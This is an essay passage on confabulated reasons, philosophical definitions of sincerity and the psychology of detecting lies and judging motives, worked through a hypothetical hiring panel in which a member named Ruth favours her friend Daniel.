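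This explanation fits the lawsuit experiment. If people had a mechanism for keeping unwelcome facts out of mind, spending a few minutes listing the weaknesses of their own case should not have overcome it so easily. The explanation fits the debaters less well, because their surplus of arguments for their own side explained little of the shift in their factual beliefs. Counting arguments is a crude measure, since it ignores how convincing a debater found each one, but something besides having more arguments for their own side probably contributed to the shift.

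The finding that people grew more confident when they expected to persuade others does not settle the matter either. An evolved habit of self-deception would produce that result, but so would thinking up things to say in one's own favour. Experimenters could try to separate the two by having some people prepare a speech that they know nobody will hear. If these people became just as confident, the preparation would be enough to explain the effect.

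### Reasons as justifications

In the theories described so far, a stated reason is an attempt to say what caused a choice. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue instead, in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others. On their account, a person asked why she did something looks for a reason her listener will accept and stops when she finds one. This would explain why people so rarely say they don't know. It would also explain why shoppers praised the knit of the stockings, since knit counts as a good reason to buy them and place in the row does not.

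Mercier and Sperber expect people to judge their own reasons less strictly than other people's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested this with a version of the choice-blindness trick. People solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. Later they judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not notice this rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong, so they could tell good arguments from bad but had not checked their own.

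This is good evidence that people set a low standard for their own reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons are unconnected to the causes. The people in the homes study had nobody to persuade and described their priorities well. A justification also works better in the long run if it is roughly true, because colleagues who have watched Ruth for years will notice if she says she always goes by references but never does. Pressure to justify themselves can therefore make people more accurate, at least about things others can check.

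Other philosophers stress how stating a reason affects later conduct. In *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015), Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin treat an explanation of oneself as partly a commitment. When Ruth tells the panel that she goes by references, they can hold her to it, and she has a reason to act accordingly next time. Her explanation may be false of this appointment but become true of the next one. The choice-blindness experiments offer some support, since participants' opinions shifted more when they explained an altered answer than when they only acknowledged it.

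Those experiments measured changes of opinion, not whether people later applied the reasons they gave. The hiring studies suggest that people often don't, since participants adjusted their criteria to suit the candidate. A reason given after the choice does little to constrain Ruth's later decisions unless someone on the panel remembers it and raises it when another friend applies.

### What a wrong explanation is good for

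Confabulated reasons can be useful even when they are wrong. Bortolotti argues that they help people see themselves as competent and largely coherent agents. On her view, the director who hired Tim is better off with an ill-grounded explanation than with none, because she can connect the decision with her other values and discuss it with people who may disagree. If she says that Tim had the most relevant experience, a colleague can answer that Arya had just as much, whereas the colleague would have no claim to dispute if she said only that she preferred him.

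Bortolotti thinks ill-grounded explanations have a drawback, because they often lead to further ill-grounded beliefs. For example, the director may also come to believe that she is good at spotting experience. But Bortolotti doubts that an accurate explanation would support the director's sense of herself as much, since being told that her choice was biased would hardly make her feel competent.

One objection is that the director has a third option, which is to say what she thinks her reason was and add that she isn't sure. Her colleague could still dispute that reason, and this might lead them to compare the applications again with the names removed. The director would feel somewhat less competent, but she had just passed over Arya for no good reason, and a second look at the application would matter more to Arya than how competent the director felt.

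## Whether someone mistaken about their own mind can be sincere

So far, sincerity has meant saying only what you think you believe. By that standard, most of the shoppers who praised the knit of their stockings were probably sincere. But some philosophers define sincerity in ways that allow a person who is wrong about her own mind to be insincere without knowing it.

### Michael's cherries and Sara's ice cream

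According to Eriksson's *Straight talk* (2009), most philosophers accept a definition of sincerity that John Searle set out in 1969. A statement is sincere if the speaker has the state of mind it expresses. An assertion expresses a belief, a promise expresses an intention, and thanks express gratitude.

Eriksson tests the standard definition of sincerity on two people who are wrong about what they like. Michael thinks he likes cherries, but he doesn't. When asked, he says "Cherries, yummy." On the standard definition he is not sincere, because he lacks the liking he expresses, although he is doing his best to tell the truth. Sara likes vanilla ice cream but thinks she dislikes it. She wants to get into an ice-cream factory to stop production, and the guards admit only people who love ice cream, so she says "Vanilla ice-cream, yummy." She means to deceive them, yet she is sincere on this definition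 because she has the liking she expresses.

Someone could accept both verdicts and say that Michael is insincere by accident, while Sara is a schemer who happens to speak sincerely. Eriksson finds that people's intuitions about such cases differ and concludes that the word "sincerity" has several meanings.

If Michael had instead said "I like cherries", he would have expressed a belief he has, so he would have been sincere even on the standard definition. Similarly, when Ruth says that the letters convinced her, she expresses a belief about the letters that she holds, even if it is false. The standard definition therefore counts people who confabulate as sincere more often than Michael's case suggests.

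### Three rival definitions

The philosopher Bernard Williams held that sincerity at its most basic is "openness, a lack of inhibition". In his view, people naturally say what they believe, while a liar has to adjust what she says. But thinking hard before answering need not make someone less sincere, and unguarded answers can be wrong. Eriksson imagines a man who says without hesitation that his girlfriend is not having an affair, though he may know that she is. On a literal reading of Williams's phrase, the man is sincere, though Williams himself would probably have disagreed.

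D. H. Mellor proposed instead that a sincere speaker says what she believes she believes, which makes Michael sincere and Sara insincere. Michael Ridge added that people can also be wrong about what their words express. In Eriksson's example, Elvis thinks that "Sorry" expresses shame, not regret. After offending Priscilla, he feels ashamed but not regretful, so he says "Sorry". He is sincere on Ridge's definition because he thinks he has the feeling that he thinks the word expresses. Ridge's definition is close to the basic sense of sincerity used so far.

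Eriksson develops a stricter definition for sincerity as a virtue. The speaker must think she has the state of mind she expresses, want her listener to learn this from what she says, and not want the listener to come away with a false idea of her mind. This excludes Saint Athanasius, whose persecutors rowed up to him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed on. He believed what he said, but he let them infer that he didn't know where Athanasius was.

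Finally, the speaker must have good grounds for expressing that state of mind. Eriksson describes David, a sex addict who has promised his wife many times to stop sleeping with other women. He means it each time but always fails. He ought to know by now that he will break the promise, so Eriksson thinks the promise is not sincere. If he had just completed a course of treatment, he would have better grounds, and the same promise could be sincere.

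People do expect speakers to have good grounds for what they say. In *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, participants in all three countries thought it nearly as acceptable to state a false belief held for good reasons as to state a true one. They objected to claims that the speaker had no good reason to believe. But these judgments are about what a speaker should say, and someone can think David should not have made the promise and still consider him sincere. Calling him insincere hides the difference between him and a husband who makes the same promise while planning his next affair.

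*Honesty and the Truth* (Dougherty, 2024) offers a way to criticise David without calling him a liar. Honest statements aim at the truth, so an ideally honest statement would also be true. A sincere speaker who is wrong is honest but not ideally honest, just as someone who can resist unhealthy food only by avoiding the shop is self-controlled but not ideally so. The drawback is that a traveller who repeats the wrong train time from an official timetable also falls short of the ideal, through no fault of his own.

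### Where the verdicts differ

We can compare the definitions using cases in which Ruth lies about her opinion of Daniel, confabulates about the letters, or deceives herself. The self-deception case has two versions. In one, her slanted reading of the letters has convinced her that Daniel is the best. In the other, she only thinks it has, and she still believes that Priya is better.

| | Has the belief she expresses | Speaks without inhibition | Says what she takes herself to believe | Meets Eriksson's stricter definition |
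|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | No | No | No | No |
| Confabulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Self-deceiver who is convinced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Self-deceiver who only thinks she is convinced | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The liar is insincere on every definition. It is less clear whether the confabulator is sincere, because that depends on how good her grounds are. Ruth trusts her memory of how she decided, as nearly everyone does. A psychologist who has taught the stocking experiment for twenty years has less excuse for doing so. On Eriksson's definition, the same sentence, spoken with the same conviction, might be sincere from Ruth and insincere from the psychologist. This result is strange if the question is whether either of them is trying to mislead the panel, but sensible if the question is whether they have taken enough care.

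The essay *On sincerity* uses "sincerity" in a further sense, for an inner freedom from pretence that is compatible with lying to other people. Its example is someone living among Nazis who is completely clear in their own mind that they hate Nazism, and who lies to their boss about being loyal to Hitler. The Ruth who only thinks she is convinced is the opposite. There is some pretence in what she tells herself, though she isn't trying to fool the panel.

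### When a belief conflicts with what the speaker thinks she believes

Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, argue that the standard definition of sincerity fails and that four proposed replacements do too, including the idea that a speaker is insincere if she does not believe that she believes what she says. Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think*, retells one of their cases. A British professor's hiring decisions and references show that deep down she thinks British degrees are superior. She is unaware of this, and after considering the evidence she has concluded that foreign degrees are just as good. To fend off funding cuts, she tells a newspaper that "British universities are the best in the world". She seems to be lying, although at some level she believes what she says.

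One could reply that the professor has both beliefs, so she is still saying something she believes to be false. But then she would also be untruthful if she told the newspaper that the degrees were equally good, and Pepp points out that this seems wrong. Her considered judgement seems to matter more to her truthfulness than the belief that shows in her hiring.

Pepp also shows how hard it is to say exactly what state of mind a liar must be in. Sue sees a man on the bus from behind, notices his beach gear, and decides that he is skipping work. Later, to get her rival Tom into trouble, she tells their boss that Tom has skipped work to go to the beach, though she has just seen him in his office. The man on the bus was Tom, returning borrowed gear. In a sense, then, Sue did believe that Tom was skipping work, yet she is plainly lying. A good definition of lying has to consider how she thinks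 of Tom as well as whom her belief is about. This is a problem for philosophers, but it need not trouble a listener, because Sue knows that she is lying.

In *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, Unnsteinsson argues against giving priority to what people consciously think. In one of his examples, a woman called Gunnvör is careful with rocks where elves supposedly live but scoffs at the suggestion that she believes in elves. She wants to dance at a club that admits only believers, so she tells the gatekeeper "I believe in elves", intending to lie. Unnsteinsson suggests that on one theory of meaning, she was sincere without intending to be. She might realise afterwards that she had told the truth.

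Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, would disagree. He considers a man with a repressed belief that he is a coward. The man thinks he doesn't believe this, but for his own reasons he says it anyway. Moran holds that he speaks insincerely, even though his words match what he actually believes about himself. Both philosophers describe something a listener might want to know. If the gatekeeper only wants to fill the club with believers, he was right to admit Gunnvör. If he wants to know whether he can trust her, it matters that she meant to deceive him.

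### Why a speaker's word is more than evidence

Moran thinks speech does more than reveal beliefs, because people who could see into each other's minds would still lose something by never speaking. A friend's face can make it obvious that she is grateful, but you may still want her to say so, because by saying it she acknowledges the feeling and addresses it to someone.

When Ruth tells the panel that Daniel is the strongest candidate, she takes responsibility for the claim, and her colleagues can ask her to explain and defend it. If they had only noticed her smiling at his name, they would have had some evidence of her opinion but no right to an explanation. This is a good reason to define sincerity by what a speaker thinks she believes, since she cannot take responsibility for a belief she doesn't know she has.

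Moran accepts that this depends on people generally being right about their own beliefs. If they were typically wrong, he thinks, sincerity might be worthless, and people would probably never have developed the practice of telling each other things. The experiments mostly cast doubt on whether people know their reasons, so Ruth's word better supports the claim that she thinks Daniel is the best than the claim that the letters persuaded her.

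In *The Importance of Sincerity*, Putriningrum objects that Moran still expects too much of sincere speakers. Someone who speaks spontaneously, or who is deceiving herself, may not realise what she is committing herself to. Putriningrum concludes that a speaker's assurance is weak support on its own, and that a listener may also need to consider things like her tone and their relationship. Ruth's case supports the objection. She can answer every question about Daniel's letters, but her colleagues will not learn from her answers that she read Priya's only once.

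### "The reason is false, so the belief is insincere"

Suppose the panel discovers that Ruth had chosen Daniel before she opened the letters. She was wrong about where her opinion came from, but she may still believe as firmly as ever that he is the best.

In André Gide's novel *Strait Is the Gate*, Alissa writes in her journal that she still runs away from Jerome even though she no longer believes in her reasons for doing so. Van Fraassen (1985), in *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire*, suggests that those reasons were never the real ones, although she sincerely believed them. If Ruth still wanted Daniel after someone showed her that his letters were forged, the panel could reasonably suspect that she too had sincerely believed in reasons that were not her real ones.

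A false reason is some evidence of lying, but how much depends on how often honest people also give false reasons. Suppose that ten out of every 100 managers who recommend a friend are lying about their opinion. These ten don't hold the opinion they state, so any reason they give for holding it is false. If half of the 90 honest managers also give a false reason, 55 managers have given one, and only ten of those are lying. A false reason therefore raises the chance that a manager is lying from 10% to about 18%.

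These figures are invented. The evidence would be stronger if the mistake were hard to make honestly. A manager who praises a letter she never opened can't easily blame her memory, though even then she may be lying only about the letter.

### "The belief is self-serving, so it is false"

Daniel may be the best candidate, whatever made Ruth think so. But the panel should give her word less weight, because she would probably have supported him even if he were not the best.

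Suppose a panel is choosing between Daniel and Priya, and before anyone speaks, it thinks each is equally likely to be better. A neutral judge picks the better candidate 80% of the time. Ruth picks Daniel 95% of the time when he is better and 60% of the time when Priya is better.

| | Chance that Daniel is better, if the judge picks Daniel | Chance that Priya is better, if the judge picks Priya |
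|---|---|---|
| Neutral judge | 80% | 80% |
| Ruth | 61% | 89% |

The 61% is 95 divided by the sum of 95 and 60. Ruth's support for Daniel is much weaker evidence than a neutral judge's, but it still counts slightly in his favour. If she would have picked him whatever his merits, her support would leave the chance at 50%. The inference requires her support to make Daniel less likely to be the better candidate, and it would never do that. If she picks Priya despite the friendship, the panel should give her opinion more weight than that of someone with no stake.

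The same caution applies to judging what a speaker believes. Van Fraassen points out that a person's words are the best guide to what she thinks when she has nothing to gain by saying them. When Ruth speaks up for Daniel, the panel has reason to doubt both whether she means it and whether she is right.

A self-serving origin does refute one kind of statement. If Ruth says that the friendship has nothing to do with her opinion, but she would not hold the opinion without it, she is wrong about that, however good Daniel is.

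### "Nobody knows their motives, so no charge of bad faith can stand"

If people are often wrong about why they believe things, it may seem unfair to accuse anyone of lying or self-deception. Van Fraassen asks whether an accusation of self-deception has *truth conditions*, the conditions under which it would be true. He observes that people have been burned at the stake over accusations, whether or not anyone could verify them.

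He tells a story about a man who arranges to meet a former lover, Mme. X, after many years. The man has written to her that every other love was insipid beside the memory of hers. A week before the meeting, he falls violently in love with a woman he meets on the Metro. He may still have wanted Mme. X back, and seized on a new love because he was afraid that she would reject him again. So the new love doesn't prove that he never wanted her and was deceiving himself.

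van Fraassen then turns to the reader who made the accusation. Perhaps a lover once betrayed this reader, who therefore sided with Mme. X. Even the man's own later admission that he deceived himself is suspect, because it is a comfort to him. If he never wanted her back, he lost nothing.

The man cannot settle the matter by looking into his own mind either. Van Fraassen describes him walking down the street, defending himself to Mme. X in his head. He is "sounding like a cheap lawyer" even though nobody else is listening, so his private thoughts may not show exactly what he believes. To check whether he is deceiving himself, he has to select evidence, weigh it and imagine other explanations, the same processes by which people deceive themselves.

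The doubt therefore applies equally to the accuser and the accused. Suppose another member of the panel, Helen, wants Priya to get the job and accuses Ruth of favouritism. Helen may have noticed Ruth's generous reading of "independent" only because she was looking for favouritism, and she may herself have excused a lukewarm letter about Priya.

But if nobody knows their own motives, Ruth doesn't know that she is being fair, and her denial is no more credible than Helen's charge. It would also be convenient for someone just accused of bias to decide that nobody can judge motives. And the claim that nobody knows their own motives is too strong, because the people who chose between homes knew a good deal about what moved them, though not everything.

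van Fraassen doesn't conclude that self-deception is impossible or that the charge is meaningless. But he thinks the charge makes sense only from the point of view of someone who doesn't share the accused person's opinion. Ruth can say that she used to deceive herself about Daniel, or that she must be deceiving herself about something. She can't sensibly say that she is now deceiving herself in thinking him the best, because to say so would be to give up the opinion. The accusation has to come from somebody else or from Ruth at a later date.

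van Fraassen thinks that no argument can remove the doubt completely, and that to believe anything about another person's mind or one's own takes some faith. His example makes the doubt as strong as possible, though, because the man's feelings are nearly all there is to go on. Other charges depend less on guessing at feelings. In the lawsuit experiment, the researchers gave people sides at random and could show that having a side biased their estimates, without knowing what any of them felt.

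Nobody can run that experiment on Ruth, but a colleague can look for places where she has broken her own rules. Van Fraassen notes that nobody can convict a person on her own grounds if her view is consistent and she treats people even-handedly. Ruth lacks that protection, because she took the same word as praise in one letter and as a warning in another. She would probably object if someone else did this.

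Helen's interest in the result is a reason to give her word less weight, but it doesn't make her charge false, any more than Ruth's friendship makes Daniel a bad candidate. If Helen shows the rest of the panel the two letters side by side, they can judge the charge without having to trust her. If she says only that she can tell from Ruth's manner, they have to choose between her word and Ruth's, and both women have something to gain.

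## Experiments on judging other people's honesty and motives

Psychologists can test a claim like Helen's, that she can tell from Ruth's manner whether Ruth is sincere. In the standard experiment, researchers ask some people to make true or false statements, for example about a news event or where they were at a certain time. Strangers then watch recordings and decide whether each statement is true or a lie. Usually half of the statements are lies, so guessing would be right about half the time.

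### How often people spot a lie

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 speakers. A typical judge saw 16 people for about a minute each, without training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe people.

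Groups of judges averaged scores from 31% to 73%, but most of the extreme scores came from small studies, where luck matters more. Police officers, psychiatrists, court judges and other professionals were somewhat more suspicious than students, but when both groups assessed the same statements, the professionals were no better at telling lies from truths.

Some psychologists think that a few people are gifted at detecting lies. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman found a minority of psychotherapists who quickly recognised lies about feelings. Bond and DePaulo instead attribute the occasional high scores mainly to chance, since many of the tests contain only a few statements. Even if such people exist, a panel could not identify them by their confidence. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reviewed 108 studies and found that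 neither confidence nor experience was significantly related to accuracy.

Bond and DePaulo warn against dismissing the 54% accuracy rate. Lies and truths differed in how honest they seemed by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. This is good evidence that people can detect lies to some extent, but the panel still needs to know how much Helen's verdict on one speaker should change its mind.

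### What a verdict of "lie" is worth

Suppose that one statement in five is a lie, and that Helen judges 1,000 statements with average skill. She labels 47% of the lies as lies, but also 39% of the true statements.

| | Lies | True statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen says "lie" | 94 | 312 | 406 |
| Helen says "true" | 106 | 488 | 594 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 406 statements she calls lies, 94 are lies. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

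chance of a lie, given the verdict "lie" = (0.47 × 0.20) / (0.47 × 0.20 + 0.39 × 0.80) = 0.094 / 0.406 ≈ 23%

Helen's verdict has raised the chance that the statement is a lie from 20% to about 23%. (The unrounded rates, 47.55% and 38.66%, give 23.5%.) If she had said "true", the chance would have fallen to about 18%. She is right about 582 of the 1,000 statements, fewer than the 800 or so that a colleague would get right by believing everybody.

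Helen's judgment might be more reliable if several colleagues agreed with her, but only if they had separate reasons. If all five members of a panel think Ruth looks shifty, they are probably reacting to the same look.

The calculation also assumes that judges catch the same share of lies however common lying is. Bond and DePaulo doubt this, because people have some idea of where to expect lies, and liars have some idea of where others will trust them. Across the studies, groups of judges who caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more true statements. If Helen were more suspicious, she would probably catch more liars but also accuse more honest people, so her verdicts would not be much more reliable.

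### Why a speaker's manner reveals so little

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond found that judges reach 54% accuracy mainly because liars and honest people behave so much alike, not because judges look for the wrong signs. People all over the world wrongly say that liars avoid eye contact. But whatever judges said about eye contact, they tended to call people liars when those people seemed incompetent or ambivalent. These impressions largely matched the ones that liars do give slightly more often.

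Liars and honest speakers behave much alike. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, report that across 88 kinds of behaviour that researchers have measured, the typical difference between the two groups is a tenth of a standard deviation, which means that they overlap by 96%. The true difference may be even smaller. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, cite a simulation in which journals slightly favoured positive results. It produced evidence much like the existing research even when no useful signs of lying existed.

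Bond and DePaulo found that judges who could see a speaker but not hear him were right about 50% of the time, and did worse than judges who only read a transcript. *I Told You So!*, a recent experiment on about 250 people, found no difference between judges who read the statements, heard them or watched them on video. Helen would probably have judged Ruth as well from the minutes of the meeting as she did by watching her face.

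Judging people's honesty by watching them can also be unfair. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people picture liars as tormented, although most liars find their lies easy to excuse. An honest person may look tormented for other reasons. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed seemed less truthful on video, whether or not they were lying. If Ruth knows that Helen suspects her, and a friend's job depends on the outcome, she may look guilty even if every word is true. She also can't count on others recognizing her honesty. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students who recorded one true and one false account of a news event expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but viewers could barely tell them apart.

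### Why people believe each other

Weak signs explain why judges are so often wrong but not why they err towards belief. The communication researcher Timothy Levine has proposed that people assume honesty by default. On Levine's truth-default theory, a listener takes each statement as true, without weighing it up, until something makes her suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction. This does her little harm if most people are honest, and it makes conversation possible.

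A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, holds that listeners do weigh the evidence. When a statement offers no good clue, they rely on what they know about such situations, including that most people tell the truth. Levine and Street compare the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments*. Both predict that people will believe most of what they hear, so evidence that they do does not favor either theory. The theories differ over whether listeners consider the possibility of a lie when nothing has prompted them to.

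The standard experiment is a poor test of how trusting people are in everyday life, because judges have to answer "truth or lie?" after every statement. They still said "truth" about 56% of the time, and Bond and DePaulo think that people outside the laboratory are more trusting than that. Judges were also more trusting after friendly contact, calling about 65% of statements true when they had talked to the speaker themselves.

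Trusting people less is unlikely to make a listener more accurate. According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, a large replication found that people who generally trust others believe more statements but are no better or worse at telling which are lies. Suspicion may also depend more on the listener than on the speaker. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* reports that judges gave too much weight to their own behaviour and too little to statistical evidence that a claim was unlikely.

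### Listening for detail

If most signs of lying are nearly useless, people might judge better by using only the best one. Verschuere and colleagues told people to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was, because honest speakers can keep drawing on memory while liars have to invent. In several of their nine studies, people who judged honesty however they liked did no better than chance, while those who rated only the detail gave clearly higher ratings to the true statements. In one study, interviewers rated detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored at least 6. They correctly classified 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars, though they judged only 44 people in all.

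The original studies found that people who judged honesty only by how detailed a statement was, using a fixed cut-off, were right 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people who considered four signs, including detail. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025), the best replication so far, repeated the comparison with 549 people and found a much smaller gap, 67% against 64%. Without the cut-off, people who used detail alone did no better than those who considered all four signs.

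Even a rule that is right two thirds of the time is wrong about many individuals. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, gives himself as an example. He has no visual memory, so he can't describe in detail even events he saw.

Some psychologists try to make lies easier to detect by making the interview harder for liars. They ask unexpected questions, encourage longer answers, or have people tell a story backwards. *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, a 2017 meta-analysis, reported 71% accuracy for these methods and 56% for ordinary ones. Critics reanalysed the same studies and found a much smaller advantage, which came mostly from the least reliable data. Brennen and Magnussen cite a later meta-analysis in which these methods correctly classified 62% of honest people and 50% of liars, little better than Bond and DePaulo's judges.

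Courts in several countries accept a method in which an assessor checks a statement for features such as unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. If the assessor sets the threshold to catch 95% of lies, she also rejects 75% of true statements. If she sets it to reject only 1% of true statements, she catches fewer than 9% of lies.

### Checking what people say

People who have uncovered a lie rarely say that the liar's behaviour gave it away. In a study that Bond and DePaulo cite, they mostly learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from other people or physical evidence. Levine therefore advises interviewers to ignore a person's manner, find out as much as they can before the interview, ask questions whose answers they can check, and revise their opinion as they learn more.

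Interviewers can also control when they reveal what they know. In the *strategic use of evidence*, the interviewer first asks for a free account, then asks about the matter in question, and only then reveals the evidence. A guilty suspect usually avoids or denies anything incriminating, so his account conflicts with the evidence. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a 2022 review, gives an example of revealing the evidence in steps. The interviewer might start by saying that someone saw the suspect near the central station recently, and end by saying that a camera filmed him taking a package from a particular locker there at 7.30 in the evening. A suspect who changes his story at each step discredits himself.

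Police trainees interviewed 82 volunteers, some of whom had committed a mock crime. Trainees who had learned this method judged 85% of their volunteers correctly, compared with 56% for those who had not. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) confirms that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often than innocent ones, especially when the interviewer reveals it late or gradually. The review recommends considerable caution about the size of some of these effects, because small studies appear to have inflated them. Innocent suspects contradict the evidence too, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further. They still consider this method the most promising one for human interviewers.

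Helen could use it on the panel. Suppose the panel reads references through a website that records who opens each file, and Helen knows that Ruth never opened Priya's last letter. If she starts with "You didn't read all of Priya's letters", Ruth can say that she ran out of time. If Helen first asks Ruth how she compared the candidates, Ruth might say that she read everything twice. The record would contradict her, but it would not show that she was lying, because she might honestly believe she had read them all.

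### Speakers who believe what they say

In nearly all the research described here, the researchers arranged for people to lie, so the liars knew they were lying. A person who believes a false statement ought to be harder to catch by any of these methods, because she has no guilt to hide, no story to invent, and no reason to avoid the evidence, since she doesn't know it is against her. Brennen and Magnussen remark that a suspect may convince himself that his lie is true, which would make it harder for an interviewer to detect, but they cite no experiment on this.

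The standard experiment also has no group of speakers who are sincerely wrong about their motives to compare with liars and people who are right. The closest evidence comes from research on memory. Julia Shaw's *Do False Memories Look Real?* (2020) used videos of people whom researchers had led to remember committing a crime or living through some other upsetting event. Viewers watched one of these people describe a false memory and a real one, and could not reliably tell which was false. Choice-blindness experiments found something similar for reasons. Raters judged people's explanations of swapped choices to be as detailed and certain as their explanations of real ones, so looking for detail would not have helped judges tell them apart.

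The polygraph, which measures bodily reactions such as sweating, doesn't obviously solve this problem. It relies on people reacting differently to a question when they lie, and someone who doesn't know she is wrong has no reason to react differently. Examiners have begun to take the problem seriously, and European Polygraph (2025) published an article on how memory distortions and confabulation affect their tests.

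If Ruth has confabulated, even a perfect lie detector would show that she isn't lying about the letters, but Helen still wouldn't know whether they had persuaded her.

### Expecting others to follow the money

A listener who can't judge a speaker by her manner may ask what she stands to gain. This is often sensible, since interests do bias what people believe, as the lawsuit and debating experiments showed. But several lines of research suggest that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others.

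Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998), in *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*, asked students whether they would give blood, some for $15 and others for nothing. The students also guessed how many of their fellow students would agree. They expected about a third to agree without payment and about 60% to agree for $15, a difference of nearly 30 percentage points. In fact, a little over 60% agreed without payment and a little over 70% agreed for $15, a difference of about 10 points.

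In another of their studies, students overestimated how much smokers and non-smokers would disagree about smoking restrictions. Brick and colleagues repeated both studies with preregistered plans and got the same pattern of results (*Self-interest Is Overestimated*, 2021). This replication makes the finding one of the more secure ones about how people judge motives.

An important strength of the blood study is that it doesn't rely on anybody's account of why they agreed, because the researchers compared a group that would be paid with one that would not. A weakness is that the students only said whether they would give blood. Some who said they would do it for free might not have gone through with it. If so, payment might matter more to actual donors than to people answering a question, and the guesses would be less wrong than they look.

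Chip Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, found a similar pattern in beliefs about work. He asked business students to predict how a bank's customer-service staff would rank several motives for doing their job. The students overestimated the importance of motives such as pay and job security, and underestimated motives such as learning new skills. Heath also cites a survey of people planning to become lawyers, in which 64% said they were going into law because it interested them or appealed to them intellectually, but only 12% thought this was true of their peers. Most thought their peers were doing it for the money.

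Most of the would-be lawyers must be wrong about something, since they are one another's peers, but they might be too cynical about the others or too flattering about themselves. We can't tell which from the survey, because it compares what people say about others with what those others say about themselves. Heath's bank study has the same limit. It shows that the students were bad at predicting how the staff would describe their own motives, but staff who tell their employer's researchers that they love learning new skills may have reasons to say so even if it isn't true.

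### Credit and blame at home

Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, separated selfishness from honest error more neatly. They asked husbands and wives what share of the responsibility they had for various good and bad things in their marriage, and what they expected their spouse to say.

Partners tended to claim too much responsibility for both good and bad things, although people expected their partners to claim too much credit for the good things and accept too little blame for the bad ones. A likely reason is that people remember what they did themselves better than what somebody else did. If a couple share the cooking equally and start equal numbers of arguments, each may claim to do 60% of the cooking and start 60% of the arguments. A husband who heard only his wife's claim about the cooking would probably attribute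 it to vanity, but vanity cannot explain her claim about the arguments.

Listeners can use this test too. If Ruth takes too much credit for the panel's good appointments, her colleagues could ask about the bad ones. If she also takes too much blame for those, she probably just remembers her own part best. If she can't recall supporting any of them, they have more reason to suspect that she is protecting herself.

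### The bias blind spot

People also see bias more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency that Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the *bias blind spot* in 2002. They described eight biases to students, including the habit of taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students thought they were less prone to these biases than the average American. In another study, the researchers asked students to compare themselves with their peers on various traits, then explained that people usually rate themselves too favourably. Of the students who had rated themselves above average, 63% still said their ratings were accurate, and another 13% said they had been too modest.

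FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, part of an online record of replications, classes the outcome of a 2021 replication as mixed. The main effect held up well, with people rating themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The outcome was mixed because people also rated themselves as having fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, which the researchers had not expected from the original study. That difference was only a third of a standard deviation, so people still rated themselves more favorably on bias.

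Pronin's explanation is that people look for their own bias by searching their minds for signs of it, but judge other people's bias by what they do and who benefits. This would explain why people admit more readily to shortcomings they can see in their own behaviour, such as putting things off, than to bias. Ruth can search her mind carefully and find only a sincere impression that Daniel's letters are better. Helen cannot see that impression, but she can see that Ruth read the word "independent" in two different ways.

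Part of the bias blind spot may come from the questions used to measure it. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) found strong evidence of the blind spot in two experiments, but its results gave most support to an explanation based on how people interpret the questions. Participants who have just read that psychologists have found a bias in people generally can hardly say that the average person lacks it, but they can still say that they lack it themselves.

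The average person can't be less biased than average, so in a representative group someone must be mistaken. But people might be entirely right about how biased others are and wrong only in exempting themselves. In the lawsuit experiment, players correctly expected their opponents to be biased. If people are wrong only about themselves, Helen has good reason to become more suspicious of her own motives, but little reason to become less suspicious of Ruth's.

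### Love on one side and hate on the other

People sometimes attribute worse motives than self-interest to their opponents. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014), in *Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict*, studied 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. They asked how much each side in the conflict acted out of love for its own people and how much out of hatred for the other. People on every side thought their own group acted more from love than hate, and the other group more from hate than love. Among Israelis, those who showed this pattern more strongly were also less willing to negotiate and less hopeful of a settlement.

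Since the same pattern appeared on opposing sides, at least some of these judgements must be wrong, but it is again hard to say whose. Republicans may imagine hatred among Democrats that isn't there, or Democrats may feel more hatred than they admit, even to themselves.

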